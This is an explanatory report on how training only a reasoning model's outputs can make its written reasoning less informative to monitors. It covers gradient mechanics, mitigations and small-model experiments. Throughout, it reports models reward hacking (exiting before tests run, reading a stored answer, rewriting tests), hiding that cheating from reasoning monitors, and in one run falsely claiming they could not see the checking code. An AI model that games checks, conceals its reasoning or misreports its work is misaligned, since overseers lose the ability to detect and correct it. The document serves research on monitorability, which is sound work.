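# How Much Does Training on Outputs Change a Model's Written Reasoning at Frontier Scale?

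## What is output-to-reasoning spillover, and why does its size matter?

Output-to-reasoning spillover is a side effect of training in which a reward based only on a model's final output also changes the reasoning it writes beforehand. It occurs in reasoning models, which are large language models that work through a problem in text before answering. Developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and the leading ones generally try to keep it informative by grading only the answer. Spillover makes this approach less effective, and how much less depends on the size of the effect in the largest models, trained as developers actually train them.

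### Reasoning models and their rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, or reasoning, in which it may try an approach, check a result and start again. It then produces the output, which is whatever a user or grader receives. This can be an answer, a message, code, or an action such as running a command on a computer. In a long task, the model alternates between reasoning and output many times. The same network writes both, and what it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

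Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely. The score may depend on the output alone, but the adjustment covers the whole attempt, including the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning to a network's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-scored answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the reward discourages in outputs, such as a plan to cheat.

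An outcome-only reward scores a model's output without using its written reasoning. The simplest kind checks whether a number matches the known solution or a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on whether code does what it should). For tasks without such a check, such as writing a summary or giving advice, developers use a preference model, which is trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people or AI raters would prefer. They also use safety graders, which are models or sets of rules that score outputs for harm, dishonesty, cheating or breaches of policy. Unit test results don't depend on how the model describes its work, but scores from preference models and safety graders can change with what an output discloses, so a model can raise those scores by leaving something out.

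### Why developers read the reasoning

Much of the case for reading a model's reasoning comes from work at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described training what was then the company's most advanced model on coding tasks. The model learned two ways to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error signal that made the testing system skip the tests. Both spread to nearly every training task.

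Simple text searches could identify the two tricks in hindsight, so the researchers could measure how well an automated monitor detected them. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a plain prompt. It caught 60% of the cheats from the actions and final outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, where the monitored model had often written down what it was about to do. For the early exit, the rates were 40% and 93%.

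Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models write out their reasoning. On hard problems, a model needs the text as working memory, because a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can only carry out a long enough series of dependent steps by writing tokens along the way. On easier problems, a model may simply tend to think aloud. A penalty could remove that tendency with little loss of performance, so it is more vulnerable than the reasoning a model needs on hard problems.

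This kind of monitoring, in which a language model reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It depends on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

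### The safeguard and the doubt about it

If a model states its bad intentions so plainly, a developer might try to train them away. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model, which had to fix small code bases so that their failing tests passed. The model was told not to edit the tests, but it was able to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed as submitted but failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests. Under the ordinary reward, the model cheated more and more and was open about it in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught almost every case.

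The researchers then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without being flagged by the monitor. The resulting model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. However, it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the reasoning no longer revealed the cheating, a result called obfuscation. In a typical example, the reasoning considered a few sensible repairs and some files to inspect, and then the model rewrote a test so that it would pass trivially.

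The harm appeared only late in training. Earlier, the penalty had produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the ordinary one, and a developer without an independent measure of cheating could not have foreseen the change. Baker and colleagues therefore advised against strong pressure on the reasoning, even if avoiding it means a somewhat weaker or more expensive model. The cheats they studied were simple enough for a model to carry out without written planning, and they thought that more complex cheats might be much harder to hide.

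In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, called monitorability fragile and asked developers to consider it when deciding how to train models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the warning in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but allowed that future research might justify training the reasoning anyway if the safety gain were large enough.

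Grading only outputs became the usual safeguard. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that OpenAI has reaffirmed that it will put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Developers have found this rule difficult to follow. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly given graders some models' reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability and kept its policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function.

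Training on outputs may change a model's reasoning even if the developer never accidentally trains on the reasoning itself, because the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues had warned that, for this reason, training outputs to follow usage policies might affect the reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues made the same point about preference models. In July 2025, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)* reported the effect in a small model and named it "feedback spillover". After training penalized the model's outputs for revealing a form of cheating, its reasoning stopped revealing it too. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The shared-weights explanation is that a habit learned for outputs carries over to the reasoning because one network produces both. The conditioning explanation is that reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring outputs is itself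 reinforced.

Korbak and colleagues listed as an open question how much direct or indirect pressure a model can undergo before its reasoning degrades. The answer matters in practice because developers have to grade outputs to make models helpful and keep them within policy. If spillover is slight, they can keep doing this and still learn a good deal from reading the model's reasoning. If spillover has nearly the same effect as grading the reasoning itself, each round of safety training on outputs also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to see, and the rule against grading reasoning gives far less protection than it seems to.

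### Spillover and its neighbours

Reasoning can become less informative for several reasons, which discussions often fail to distinguish. One is direct pressure, in which a grader reads the reasoning, by design or by accident. A penalty on the length of the reasoning is also direct pressure, because the developer computes it from the reasoning, even if it targets no particular words. Another reason is spillover, in which the grader sees only the output and favours or penalises something in it, and the reasoning shifts the same way.

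Drift can occur even when the reward doesn't favour any particular wording. When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps its reasoning in ordinary English, and Korbak and colleagues point to earlier research in which models trained on outcomes moved away from it. Drift and spillover both result from rewards computed without looking at the reasoning, but only in spillover does the change match what the grader penalised. For example, it is spillover if the reasoning stops mentioning test edits after a safety grader marks down messages that admit to them, and drift if long training on mathematics fills the reasoning with odd abbreviations.

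Some cases fall between these categories. Human raters may see a summary of the reasoning before they choose between two outputs, so their reactions to the summary affect the preference model, even though that model later scores only outputs. Baker and colleagues describe another case from their own work. They fixed the training tasks in which the monitor had caught cheating, but the reward could still reinforce any cheating that did not appear in the reasoning. They had found no evidence of harm from this, and expected such pressures to matter less than training against a monitor.

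Other changes have little to do with what graders prefer. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), stronger base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening in frontier models, some faster than they had expected, but that alone doesn't show that spillover is the cause.

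It also matters what sort of information goes missing. Readability is whether a person or another model can understand the reasoning, and faithfulness is whether the reasoning states the considerations that drove the output. Baker and colleagues use a narrow, testable definition of faithfulness, in which reasoning is faithful with respect to a property of the output, such as whether it involves cheating, if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. Reasoning in French can be faithful and still useless to a monitor that knows only English. Reasoning can also be readable but unfaithful. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their chains of thought. The kind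 of spillover that worries developers would similarly leave the reasoning fluent but missing a relevant fact, so a check on readability alone would not detect it.

Obfuscation is easy to mistake for success, because a model that stops writing about cheating may have either stopped cheating or learned to hide it. The reasoning alone is not enough to tell which, so researchers need independent evidence of the behaviour. Baker and colleagues got theirs by undoing the model's edits to the tests. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues set coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so a pass proves that the model subverted the tests.

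### Two measures of size

With such evidence, a researcher can calculate the verbalisation rate, which is the share of known cases of the behaviour in which the reasoning mentions it. One measure of spillover is how much this rate falls when training penalises only outputs, with the behaviour held constant. The comparison should be with a model that had the same amount of training but no penalty, because drift could lower the rate by itself.

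A fall of 15 percentage points, say, is hard to judge in isolation. The spillover ratio divides it by the fall that the same penalty causes when the grader reads the reasoning directly. If *V* is the verbalisation rate after each kind of training,

spillover ratio = (*V* without penalty − *V* with output penalty) ÷ (*V* without penalty − *V* with direct penalty).

A ratio of 0 means the output penalty did not change the reasoning, and a ratio of 1 means hiding the reasoning from the grader had no benefit.

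In an invented example, a developer trains three copies of a model and gives each the same 1,000 coding tasks. The first copy, trained without a penalty, edits the tests in 200 tasks and mentions this in its reasoning in 180 of them, or 90%. The second was trained with a grader that penalised any admission of test-editing in the final message. It also edits the tests in 200 tasks, and its reasoning mentions this in 150 of them, or 75%. For the third copy, the same grader penalised admissions in the reasoning instead, and the reasoning mentions only 30 of 200 edits, or 15%. Compared with the first copy, the rate falls by 15 percentage points when the penalty applies to the final message and by 75 when it applies to the reasoning, so the spillover ratio is 15/75, or 0.2.

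Suppose instead that the output penalty had cut the cheating to 100 cases, and the model had mentioned 90 of them in its reasoning. The number of mentions would have halved, but the rate would still be 90%, so there would be no spillover to report. Even then, the researcher should check that the remaining cheats are similar to the earlier ones, since the penalty might mainly remove elaborate cheats that require written planning and leave the simple ones.

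The ratio also has weaknesses. A fall of 1 point from spillover against 5 from the direct penalty also gives 0.2, though few developers would worry about a fall that small. When the direct penalty has hardly any effect, the ratio is mostly noise. The ratio can also change during training, because direct pressure can't lower the rate much further once it is close to zero, while a slower spillover effect may still be growing. Readers therefore need both the fall and the ratio, along with the amount of training behind them.

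Figures from frontier developers seldom allow either calculation. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the closest ones, from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The verbalisation rate therefore fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a drop of about 25 points, or a little over a quarter of its starting value. Hacking-related words became 61% rarer over the same run, so a simple word count would have made the loss look about twice as large. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, such mentions stayed roughly constant. That would put the spillover ratio near zero if the grader was still penalising hacking in the outputs. The quoted passage does not specify whether it was, and without that penalty there would have been no spillover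 to measure.

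## How can a reward that never reads the reasoning change it?

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up to the research note that named feedback spillover. It gives a formula for how reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights. A penalty on outputs can change the reasoning through two parts of this formula, which correspond to the conditioning route and the shared-weights route.

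### The gradient

Given a prompt *x*, the model writes reasoning *z* with probability p(z | x), and then output *y* with probability p(y | x, z). The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the two. The attempt earns R_task for solving the task, plus R_out, which is zero or negative depending on what the output contains. Neither reward depends on the reasoning text.

Training tries to increase the expected reward J, which is the average reward over all the attempts the model might make. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how much J would change if each weight rose slightly, and training moves the weights in that direction. The reward for a given attempt is fixed, so J changes only because the probabilities change. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Therefore

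∇J = E[ (R_task + R_out) × ( ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z) ) ]

Here E is the average over attempts. The expression ∇ log p(z | x) is the change in the weights that would make this reasoning more likely, and ∇ log p(y | x, z) is the change that would make this output more likely after this reasoning.

Real training estimates the average from samples. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a typical version, in which the model attempts each prompt several times. Each attempt gets an "advantage", the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. This advantage multiplies the gradient of every token in the attempt, in both the reasoning and the output.

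Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. The two that contain R_task train the model to reason and answer in ways that solve the task. The product R_out × ∇ log p(y | x, z) makes penalised outputs less likely, as the developer intends. The product R_out × ∇ log p(z | x) makes the reasoning that preceded a penalised output less likely too, which is the conditioning route.

The conditioning route changes the reasoning only if some pieces of reasoning lead to outputs with a higher average penalty than others. If the average penalty is the same after all reasoning, its effect on the reasoning averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to one and training can't make every possible chain of thought less likely at once. Differences in the average penalty arise easily, though. A commenter on the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* suggested that writing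 a word once makes a model more likely to write it again, so avoiding it in the reasoning helps keep it out of the output. The research team replied that this was what they meant by conditional spillover.

In the shared-weights route, training the model to produce the output the developer wants also affects its reasoning, because the same weights determine both. A step that changes the probability of the output, p(y | x, z), generally changes the probability of the reasoning, p(z | x), as well. To a first approximation, the size of that change is the step size times the dot product of the two probabilities' gradients. For example, weight changes that stop the output from mentioning something may also make the reasoning less likely to mention it, even if the change in reasoning earns no reward.

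The simplest case is a penalty on a single word. The last layer of a language model has weights for each token that help determine how likely the model is to write it. One of the note's experiments penalised the word "detector", and lowering the weights for that word makes it rarer everywhere, including in the reasoning. One commenter raised this possibility, and the authors agreed that it was a strong reason to be sceptical of the single-word results in isolation. Partly for this reason, they had also used a language model to judge what the output disclosed. Another commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between reasoning and final response, which in the formula means a smaller overlap between the gradients.

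### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a task with a trick, and a safety grader subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the output mentions the trick. The model's reasoning is either candid, in which case it names the trick, or quiet. Both kinds are equally likely at the start, and both always solve the task, for a reward of 1. The output mentions the trick with probability 0.8 after candid reasoning and 0.2 after quiet reasoning. The expected rewards are

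candid: 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

quiet: 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Outputs that follow candid reasoning score 0.15 below the average of 0.75, and those that follow quiet reasoning score 0.15 above it. Training therefore reinforces quiet reasoning, even though the grader never saw any reasoning.

Suppose a single adjustable number, the log-odds, sets how often the model is candid. The training pressure on that number equals the gap in reward times the share of candid attempts times the share of quiet ones. At the start, with a reward gap of 0.3 and half the attempts candid, the pressure is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. When only a tenth of attempts are candid, it is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.027. The decline in candor slows but continues as long as the reward gap remains.

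However, training also changes the output at the same time. If the model learns never to mention the trick in its output, whatever the reasoning contains, both kinds of reasoning earn 1. With no gap in reward, the conditioning route stops changing the reasoning. Candid reasoning that has already disappeared doesn't return, because it now earns nothing extra. How much candid reasoning is lost depends on how large the gap was and how long it lasted.

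Now suppose the model needs to write about the trick to carry it out. Candid reasoning solves the task with probability 0.9 and quiet reasoning with probability 0.5, while the mention rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is then 0.5 for candid reasoning and 0.4 for quiet reasoning, so training reinforces candid reasoning despite the penalty.

| Situation | Expected reward, candid | Expected reward, quiet | Reasoning that training favours |
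|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.60 | 0.90 | Quiet |
| Output mentions the trick half as often as at the start | 0.80 | 0.95 | Quiet, but less strongly |
| Output never mentions the trick | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Quiet reasoning cuts task success from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Candid |
| The same, with a penalty of 0.8 per mention | 0.26 | 0.34 | Quiet |

As the last row shows, a large enough penalty can suppress even useful reasoning. Candid reasoning earns more reward only while the task success it adds (0.4) exceeds the penalty times the difference in mention rates (0.6), which means a penalty below about 0.67. If the output stops mentioning the trick before that point, the expected rewards are 0.9 with candid reasoning and 0.5 without it, and the task reward pulls the reasoning back towards candour.

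### What determines the size

In the example, the size of the effect depends on how closely the output follows the reasoning, how fast the output can change without the reasoning changing, and whether the task needs the content that the penalty discourages. All three can vary across models and tasks.

Researchers can test how closely outputs follow reasoning by giving one model's reasoning to another. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. When the model used its own reasoning, its code passed the hidden tests 12.0% of the time. They then trained a repaired version whose reasoning was more informative about its code. When the original model was given the repaired version's reasoning, its code passed 47.6% of the time, close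 to the repaired version's 48.2%. Because the code's behavior depended so heavily on the reasoning before it, a penalty on that behavior would put strong pressure on the reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt found a much weaker link between output and reasoning. One of their tasks asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded only answers that exceeded it. All three models they trained learned to exceed the limit every time, by up to a factor of three, though in their reasoning they mostly still planned to stay within it. The advantage applied to the reasoning tokens too, so training could have changed the reasoning by the conditioning route, but it largely did not. This fits the formula, because once the models wrote long answers even after planning short ones, that planning no longer lowered the reward.

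Loose coupling between reasoning and output protects the reasoning from this pressure, but it can also make the reasoning useless to a monitor. Across Yan and Hewitt's three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the attempts that exploited the faulty reward. The worked example is more benign, because the output only stops admitting the trick, and the reasoning still describes it. Yan and Hewitt's case is more dangerous because the model's actions, and not just its account of them, did not match its reasoning.

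How quickly the output adapts affects the two routes in opposite ways. If the model quickly learns to leave something out of its output, the gap that drives the conditioning route soon closes. But the same weight changes can carry over to the reasoning, depending on whether the model learns something like "leave this out of final messages" or "don't write about this". When the task requires the content, both routes are weakened, because the product R_task × ∇ log p(z | x) reinforces useful reasoning regardless of which route was eroding it. How often real tasks require it is an empirical question.

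### Normalisation and the pull towards the starting model

Practical training algorithms change the rewards before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Subtracting the average cancels any penalty that applies equally to every attempt, so such a penalty has no effect on either route.

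Dividing by the spread can greatly enlarge a small penalty. Suppose four attempts all solve the task and two of them mention the trick. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 0.005 gives the same advantages. If two attempts had failed the task, one with a mention and one without, the difference between success and failure would account for most of the spread. The smaller penalty would then shift an attempt's advantage by only about 0.01.

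Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves a version of this result for groups in which every attempt fails, and the same algebra holds when every attempt succeeds. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Three settings of the bonus, spanning a tenfold range, produced advantages of similar size, and task success fell to 1% or less in all three. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus. The experiment didn't test a penalty on disclosure, so it supports the algebra but not any particular estimate of spillover.

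This enlargement strengthens both routes because the advantage multiplies the gradients of both the reasoning and the output. But it also makes the output adapt faster, so it could increase or reduce the overall effect on the reasoning. It keeps the pressure up as mentions become rare. If only one of eight successful attempts contains a mention, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6 however small the penalty is. The pressure disappears only in groups with no mentions.

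Some developers' algorithms behave differently. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant called Dr.GRPO leave out the division. Their method normalises each reward separately and then applies the developer's chosen weights, so a small weight keeps a penalty small relative to the task reward, even in groups where all attempts succeed. A penalty's nominal size is therefore a poor guide to the pressure it exerts unless the reader knows the algorithm.

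Training may also include a penalty for departing from the starting model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities, and a coefficient β sets how much it counts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible result of such training is the starting model's distribution, reweighted by reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole trajectories. For reasoning and output together, the result is

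p*(z, y | x) ∝ p₀(z, y | x) × exp(R / β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability, p* the best achievable one, R the total reward, and ∝ means "proportional to".

In the worked example with β = 0.5, an attempt that mentions the trick keeps about 37% of the weight of one that does not. Summed over outputs, the share of candid reasoning falls from 50% to 36%. As β approaches zero, it falls to 20%, the share of candid reasoning among the starting model's attempts that did not mention the trick. The KL penalty thus limits how much candid reasoning is lost through the conditioning route, but it also prevents the effect from disappearing completely. An output that never mentions the trick is a bigger departure from the starting model after candid reasoning than after quiet reasoning, so quiet reasoning keeps an advantage.

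This ideal result depends only on the reward and the starting probabilities, so the shared-weights route doesn't affect it. If a habit spreads to the reasoning without raising the reward, it increases the KL penalty with no benefit, so training should eventually undo it. But real training may stop well before that point, and a network may be unable to separate the reasoning from the output perfectly.

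The effect also depends on which text the penalty covers. Anwar and colleagues wanted the reasoning to improve, so they penalised changes in the output given the reasoning and left the reasoning itself free to change. If training also penalised disclosure, the same setup would discourage changes in how the model goes from reasoning to output, so the reasoning would be easier to change.

### Blocking one route at a time

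Two changes to training each block one of the routes. The first, "mind and face", uses one model (the mind) to write the reasoning and another (the face) to read it and write the output. Each model has its own weights and learns only from the text it wrote, so a habit that the face learns can't spread to the mind through shared weights. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project originally proposed it as "Shoggoth + Face".

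R_out can still change the reasoning through conditioning, because the mind receives the full reward and can raise R_out by writing reasoning that leads the face to safe-looking outputs. The researcher Abram Demski made a related point in a comment, arguing that even if nobody trains the reasoning to deceive, training still shapes it to help a deceptive face. He called the mind-and-face setup "great as a science experiment" but didn't think it made much sense as a safety method for deployed models.

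Running two models also requires keeping both sets of weights in memory, and the face has to process the text so far before it can continue. According to the research note, this at most doubles the computation. The note's unoptimised runs took 30% longer, and a smaller face might reduce the overhead.

The other change is "reward targeting", which removes the output penalty from the update to the reasoning. The gradient becomes

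E[ R_task × ∇ log p(z | x) + (R_task + R_out) × ∇ log p(y | x, z) ]

With reward targeting, the reasoning earns credit only for solving the task, while the output still receives the penalty. This removes the conditioning route but not the shared-weights route, since one network still writes both texts. Anwar and colleagues used a similar split in models of up to 120 billion parameters, applying one training signal only to reasoning tokens and another only to output tokens, so separating the signals is feasible well beyond the smallest models. Reward targeting requires separate values for R_task and R_out, so a developer can't use it with a preference model that returns only one overall score for helpfulness, tone and disclosure.

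Drori and colleagues trained models with no penalty, with the ordinary penalty, with each change alone, and with both together. Comparing such runs can measure each route's effect separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verbalisation rate is 90% without a penalty and 50% with one. With reward targeting it is 65%, so the shared-weights route alone lowers the rate by 25 points. With mind and face it is 75%, so the conditioning route alone lowers it by 15. These two effects add up to the full 40-point drop, but in real runs they need not. Under reward targeting, for instance, the reasoning may stay candid for longer, so the output continues to be penalised and the model has more to unlearn. That would enlarge the shared-weights effect that the run is supposed to measure.

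Using both changes together removes R_out from every update to the mind, but the penalty can still affect the mind indirectly by changing how the face responds to reasoning. This can change which reasoning solves the task. If the face learns to abandon the trick whenever the reasoning mentions it, the task reward alone will train the mind to stop mentioning it. Researchers therefore need to check task performance as well as the verbalisation rate, particularly because Drori and colleagues found that the combined changes sharply reduced the training reward in one of their settings.

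## How large was the effect in small experiments?

The effect was large in small models. Penalising one word in the output could remove that word from the reasoning almost completely. When a language-model judge penalised outputs that disclosed a cheat, the trained model's reasoning disclosed it less than half as often. Most of this evidence comes from one team, which worked with open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on tasks it had designed to provoke the effect.

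### Forbidden words

The team met through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. For *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT (research note)*, Luke Marks and Jacob Drori, with their mentors Alex Cloud and Alex Turner, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, on text puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. In the simplest runs, the reward was

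reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − min(*a* × *n*, *b*)

where *n* is the number of times a forbidden word appears in the output, *a* is the cost of each use and *b* is the maximum penalty. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, three uses would cost 0.3 and ten would cost 0.5.

The first puzzle described objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and listed which of them activated a detector. The model had to work out whether a new object would also activate it, and answer with a brief explanation. The forbidden word was "detector". In one run, which the team called cherry-picked, the word disappeared from the reasoning, while it remained frequent in a run without the penalty. Results varied across the other runs, but the penalty clearly made the word rarer in the reasoning. The model had nothing to hide in this task, so the result shows a change in vocabulary, not concealment.

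The second task did involve cheating. The model saw a grid of zeros and ones and had to submit the size of the largest connected group of ones. It could run commands in a folder containing one file, a short program that checked its answer. The team had added a random nonzero number to the stored answer, so a correct count always failed. To pass, the model had to open the file and copy the answer from a variable named GROUND_TRUTH, or rewrite the file to accept any answer.

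A penalty on the phrase "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated it from the reasoning and did not affect task performance. The model still read the variable. However, the excerpts the team posted under the research note suggest that the penalty did not hide much. The model typically wrote "answer" instead, and in one excerpt it wrote that the verifier was expecting the answer 22. A search for the penalized phrase would miss that sentence, but a person or a language model reading the reasoning could still see that something was wrong.

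### A judge in place of a word list

A penalty that the model can't evade with a synonym is a better test. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether the model was talking about reading the checking program. To set the penalty, the judge saw only the model's short explanation of why it was running each command, not the reasoning or the commands themselves. The team told the judge to answer 0 if the model was undoubtedly reading the program and 1 otherwise. They converted the judge's probabilities for these answers into a graded penalty, which rose with the judge's confidence that the model was reading the program. The judge also scored the reasoning, but the team did not use that score in training.

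These runs lasted 10,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, commenting on the research note, said the judge penalty computed on the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13. Early in training, the model openly discussed the stored answer in its reasoning. Later, it worked through the grid again and didn't mention the program. Its outputs also became actively misleading. In most attempts, it claimed that it couldn't see the checking code, even though it read that code in the same turn. The team did not observe this in runs without the penalty.

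The penalty also reduced the pass rate, from 93.8% to 82.6%. Shah suggested that rewards that lead to obfuscation may make a model less competitive, or that the penalty may have reduced the bad behaviour. The second explanation can account for only part of the result. Passing required cheating, so successful cheating fell by about an eighth, while the score on the reasoning fell by about three fifths. The lost passes could explain most of that fall only if the model's reasoning had been far more candid in them than in the rest.

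Marks answered the first point with a longer run. After 40,000 episodes, the judge penalty on the reasoning had fallen to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, higher than the average for the shorter runs. The loss in performance had shrunk while the reasoning became less informative. This was a single run, and Marks gave no figure for an unpenalised run of the same length, so some of the further fall in the penalty may be drift.

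### The follow-up on three tasks

In November 2025, Drori, Marks and colleagues extended the work to new tasks and somewhat larger models. They also applied each output check to the reasoning, without training on the result. They called the share of reasoning that the check flagged the "detection rate". All their figures are averages of ten runs.

The first task was a version of the terminal puzzle, now with Qwen3-8B. One set of runs penalised the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the checking program, and another used a language-model judge. The second task asked Qwen-14B to factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8, with a penalty if the output contained the derivative in fully expanded form. In the third, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the team had chosen at random, so it could reliably find them only from a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that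 a professor had given the answer. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint.

The penalty lowered the detection rate in every setting. The team also tested its two mitigations, "mind and face" (separate models) and reward targeting. The table shows results for the penalty alone and with both mitigations.

| Task and penalty | Detection rate, ordinary penalty | Detection rate, both mitigations | Training reward, both mitigations |
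|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, word "verifier" | 0 | About 0.85 | About 1.0 |
| Terminal, judge | 0.06 | About 0.21 | About 0.53 |
| Polynomial, expanded derivative | Near 0 | About 0.26 | About 1.0 |
| Hints, judge | Far below the unpenalised rate | Similar to the unpenalised rate | Near 0 |

In the terminal task with a judge, the detection rate without any penalty was 0.17, so the ordinary penalty removed about two thirds of it, close to the three-fifths fall in the July runs. But the starting rate was low. The model nearly always submitted the correct answer, which it could get reliably only from the checking program, yet the judge found this in the reasoning only about one time in six.

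Neither study included runs that penalised the reasoning directly, so the spillover ratio is unknown, but these figures give a lower limit. A direct penalty can't push a rate below zero, so the most it could remove is the whole unpenalised rate. If the judge's scores are a fair substitute for verbalisation rates, the ratio was at least 0.19/0.32 (about 0.6) in the July runs and at least 0.11/0.17 (about 0.65) in the follow-up. For the word "verifier", the output penalty already brought the rate to about zero, so a direct penalty could have done no more. Hiding the reasoning from the grader gave little protection in these tasks.

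### What the mitigations recovered

The July team had tried only mind and face, which uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. In 5 of 10 runs with "ground truth" as the forbidden phrase, the phrase was more common in the reasoning than in the ordinary penalty runs. The team took the incomplete recovery as some evidence for the conditioning route, which using separate models does not block.

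The combination worked much better in the terminal task. With the judge, it raised the detection rate slightly above the level without a penalty and earned a higher reward than the ordinary penalty did (0.53 against 0.45). The model could therefore satisfy the grader and still reason openly, so the loss of candour in the ordinary runs was not needed for a higher reward. In the polynomial task, the combination restored most of the missing derivatives at the same reward.

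In the hint task, each mitigation reduced the training reward, and using both together brought it close to zero. A total near zero could mean that the model answered wrongly, or that it answered correctly and still incurred the penalty. In either case, the model had failed to learn the rewarded behavior, so its candid reasoning is poor evidence that the combination solves the problem in this task. Each mitigation alone reduced the reward less but also preserved less disclosure.

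### Changed reasoning and hidden behaviour

In the terminal and hint tasks, the correct answers were random, so we can tell that the behaviour continued while the detection rate fell. A model that regularly submits the right number must have got it from the checking program, and a model that regularly picks the right option must have used the hint. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the program or the hint, it leaves out something relevant to the answer.

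The polynomial task offers no such evidence. A reader of the follow-up pointed out that the team had defined the bad behaviour as writing the expanded derivative, so reasoning without the derivative did not contain the behaviour. Drori and colleagues agreed, and now describe the task as a case where output training greatly changed the kind of reasoning a model does, not as obfuscation.

The change is still notable because Qwen-14B did not use the product rule before training, even though the prompt included worked examples that used it to avoid the expanded form. After training with a penalty on only the output, the expanded form disappeared from the reasoning and the model still solved the problems. The penalty had changed how the model did the mathematics, or at least how it wrote it down. The team checked for an exact string, so they could have missed a derivative written in different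 notation.

The other results also involve omission, not secret code. In the comments on the research note, one reader distinguished obfuscated reasoning, which leaves something out, from steganographic reasoning, which hides it in text that appears to be about something else. The team agreed that it had shown only the first, and expected the second to be hard to produce by training on outputs alone. A researcher from another project replied that penalizing certain names in the reasoning itself had taught a model to use nicknames or filler words instead, even for names it had never seen in training. The researcher doubted that an output penalty would do this, because the model doesn't need to repeat a name after it finishes reasoning and can simply drop it.

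### How hard was the effect to obtain?

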